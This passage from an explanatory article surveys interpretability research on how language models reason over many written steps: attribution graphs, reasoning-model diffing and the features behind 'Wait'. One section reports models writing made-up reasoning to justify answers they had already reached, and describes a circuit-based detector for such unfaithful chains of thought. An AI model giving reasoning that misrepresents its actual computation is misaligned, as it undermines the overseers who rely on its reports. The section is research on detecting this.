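*Opening the Black Box*, the survey of multi-step reasoning, describes components that seem suited to this loop. Cabannes and colleagues found "iteration heads", which attend to the model's earlier output to carry an intermediate result forward. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5". Zhang and colleagues found neurons in later layers that correspond to the possible states of a problem and update with each written step. The updates still worked when some written steps were noisy or missing.

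That last result suggests that the text isn't always the only record. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues, which *Opening the Black Box* also covers, models solved complex problems after writing only filler such as rows of dots. The dots don't contain intermediate results, so the benefit must come from extra computation at those positions, which the model can use at later tokens through attention but which isn't visible in the text.

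### From an important sentence to a circuit

A solution of several thousand tokens is too long to trace in full, so a researcher first has to find the sentences that matter. Macar and colleagues argued in 2025 that this requires resampling. Suppose the sentence "each click also moves the mirror image" appears halfway through a solution. The researcher has the model continue from there 100 times, and it reaches the right move 90 times. She then replaces the sentence with a different one and generates another 100 continuations. Only 40 of these reach the right move, so the original sentence raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with its replacement.

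She could also mask the sentence by stopping later tokens from attending to it while leaving the rest of the text in place. Both methods can underestimate a sentence's importance, because the model may reach the same idea in other words after resampling, and a later sentence may still state the conclusion after masking.

The next step is to trace circuits at particular tokens in the important sentences. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, choose tokens that the model was fairly uncertain about and whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence or what the model predicts next. This reduced the number of tokens to trace by 62 to 69 per cent and roughly halved peak memory use. An older method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of their four datasets.

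Finally, the researcher joins the graphs. If the graph for the chosen move shows a strong contribution from the word "mirror", she makes another graph for the token at which the model wrote "mirror", and continues backward. Several things get lost at these joins:

- Each graph explains why a token was likely, but the model usually picks among likely tokens at random. If "mirror" had a probability of 0.3, no circuit explains why it appeared this time.
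- The word stands in for everything that passed between the two steps. Later heads may also have read activations at that position that the word doesn't express.
- Resampling measures a sentence's importance over many continuations, while a graph describes a single run. The circuit in that run may not be the usual one.
- Gaps accumulate. If each of four graphs accounts for 80 per cent of the influence on its token, and the gaps are independent, the chain accounts for 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

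She can recover some of this by intervening across a join. She could change the features that led to "mirror", let the model write the rest, and count how often the final move changes.

### What reasoning training changed

Companies train current models to write long reasoning before they answer. Comparing a model before and after this training is another way to find the components involved. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model after further training on 800,000 samples from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

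Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a transcoder adapter learns only the difference that training made to an MLP:

MLP before training + adapter ≈ MLP after training

This difference was much simpler than the full computation. An adapter with about 1.4 active features per token in each layer was enough for most of the group's analysis, whereas ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200.

The adapters cover only the MLPs, so the group checked whether the changes in attention could explain the new behaviour. They built a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention layers and the old MLPs. It showed little sign of reasoning and wrote short answers. With the adapters added, the hybrid wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and usually recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The changes to the MLPs are evidently necessary, but they may not be enough on their own, because the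 group never ran the adapters without the new attention layers.

A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them. About 48 per cent looked like features found in any language model, and 37 per cent responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6 per cent were directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that the training added more knowledge of the subject than machinery for reasoning. However, their next experiment shows that the number of features is a poor measure of their effect.

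### The graph behind "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" in the middle of their reasoning, which looks as if they have noticed a possible mistake. In one of the group's examples, the model had to find the sum of all bases greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, it correctly wrote that the bases are 21 and 49 and that their sum is 70, but its most likely next token was still "Wait".

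The attribution graph for that token contained two main kinds of adapter feature. Output features raised the logits of hesitation words. Template features fed into the output features and were active only on the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. The output features also got input directly from the text's tokens. Earlier hesitation words made another "Wait" more likely, which is similar to how an induction head behaves.

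The proposed answer, 70, did not contribute meaningfully. The group also found no adapter features for checking the answer or for doubt about it. Graphs for other cases looked similar, including one where a misprint in the question seemed to confuse the model.

The group then searched all 229,000 adapter features and found 4,812 output features and 811 template features, together 2.4 per cent of the total. They removed these features from the full adapter and, separately, added them to the hybrid.

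| Adapter features in the model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except output features | 1.5 |
| All except output and template features | 0.5 |
| Template features only | 0.2 |
| Output features only | 1.5 |
| Output and template features only | 8.2 |

Changing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Removing both kinds reduced the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy.

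So a "Wait" in the text is weak evidence that the model has found something wrong. The model may still check its work. The graphs describe changes in the MLPs, so they could omit a check that works by changing where heads attend. Checking could also begin after the word, once the model has committed to reexamining its work. The drop on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, is consistent with that.

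### New mechanisms, or old ones at the right time?

The input to the "Wait" features came largely from the original model's representations, which suggests that training mostly led the model to use what it already represented in new situations. Hu's team say this supports an earlier finding by Ward and colleagues that reasoning training repurposes existing representations for backtracking.

Other studies they cite also suggest that training draws on abilities the base model already has. Liu and colleagues found that base models reflect on their own answers as reasoning models do. Venhoff and colleagues got reasoning behaviour from a base model by adding vectors to its activations at selected points, and Muennighoff's group did so by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. In an earlier study of how models keep track of objects, Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism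 the model already had. Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe results are consistent with this, since a probe could read the same properties of the board from their models before and after reinforcement learning.

But "at the right time" may overstate how well the model times its hesitation. Features that depend on the format of the conversation and on earlier hesitation words make it hesitate often, even after a correct answer. The evidence also comes from small models, and the one Hu's team studied learned by imitating a larger model's text. Reinforcement learning on new games, with a reward for winning, could produce a mechanism that imitation doesn't. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different team, lists a unified theory among the things the field still lacks.

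### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

Much of the circuit work is needed because a model's explanation of its moves is not always accurate. Shen's team tried to detect inaccurate explanations using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a collection of written solutions that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Most of the unfaithful solutions either made up reasoning to justify an answer the model had already reached, or had steps that sound coherent but don't depend properly on the question or lead to the answer.

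For each sentence of a solution, the team traced a small circuit at the selected tokens and compressed it into a vector. They made a second vector by averaging the model's layer-15 activations over the sentence's tokens. They linked the sequence of circuit vectors into one graph and the sequence of sentence vectors into another, then trained the system so that the distance between the two graphs was small for faithful solutions and large for unfaithful ones.

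The method classified 69 to 78 per cent of solutions correctly, depending on the dataset, while the best alternative on each dataset reached 58 to 74 per cent. A simple alternative, which removes steps and checks whether the answer changes, reached 37 to 72 per cent. So circuits seem to add information that the text lacks, although the method still misclassified at least a fifth of solutions on every dataset.

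This accuracy measures only how well the detector matches labels that people assigned from visible signs in the solutions. Nobody knows what the model had computed, and the detector could score well by learning activation patterns that correlate with those signs. The sentence vectors also come from inside the model, so the system compares two kinds of internal data and never checks whether a written claim such as "I subtract 3" matches a subtraction in the model.

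The method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out the closed models with the best scores on ARC-AGI-3. It transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects. In most of those tests, a detector trained on one and tested on the other had less than half the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of a detector trained on the subject being tested. Researchers would probably need labelled solutions from games to use the method on a game.

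### One circuit reused, or a whole procedure

There are two views of what an explanation of this learning should look like. On the first, it should consist of a circuit that the model reuses at every step and a description of what the text stores. The weights are the same for each token, so a small mechanism can carry out a long computation by repeatedly reading the last interim result, updating it and writing the new one. Iteration heads and state-tracking neurons are good evidence that such mechanisms exist.

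On the second view, the explanation should cover the whole procedure, with circuits as its parts. Learning a game involves exploring, forming a hypothesis, testing it and sometimes giving it up, and these stages need different computations. Astra's two scores support this view. The weights, and so the available circuits, were the same with both harnesses, but the score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the model could keep more of its earlier work. A description of the circuits alone couldn't account for that increase.

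Some of the procedure may even happen outside the network. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. The ~99% score is self-reported, and for games with low scores they kept the better of two runs. When a model plans this way, the program does some of the looking ahead that a circuit would otherwise have to do.

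The first view works well when all the steps are alike, as in counting. For an unfamiliar game, the second view seems closer to what Patel was asking about. Its weakness is that the easiest way to describe a procedure is to infer it from the text, which can be misleading. Someone who read "Wait" after the answer 70 would naturally list a checking stage, but the graph shows no sign of one at that token. Each stage in the description therefore needs its own test inside the model.

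### The take-away game in written steps

With moves of 1, 3 or 4, a model could solve the take-away game by labelling each pile size, from the smallest up, as winning or losing for the player about to move. A pile of 0 is losing, 1 is winning, 2 is losing, and 3 and 4 are winning. For 5, the model subtracts each permitted move, looks up the labels of 4, 2 and 1 in its own text, finds that 2 is losing and writes "5 is winning, take 3". Each line needs only subtraction and retrieval, which heads like those in earlier studies might handle, and a pile of 15 needs more lines but no deeper circuit. To test whether the model uses its written labels, a researcher could change only the label of 2 to "winning" before the model reaches 5. No move from 5 would then lead to a pile labelled as losing, so a model that uses the labels should call 5 a losing pile. If it still wrote "take 3", the answer must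 have come from another source, such as a fresh calculation or a remembered strategy. To explain why the model started from the empty pile, the researcher would still have to trace the first few tokens of the solution.
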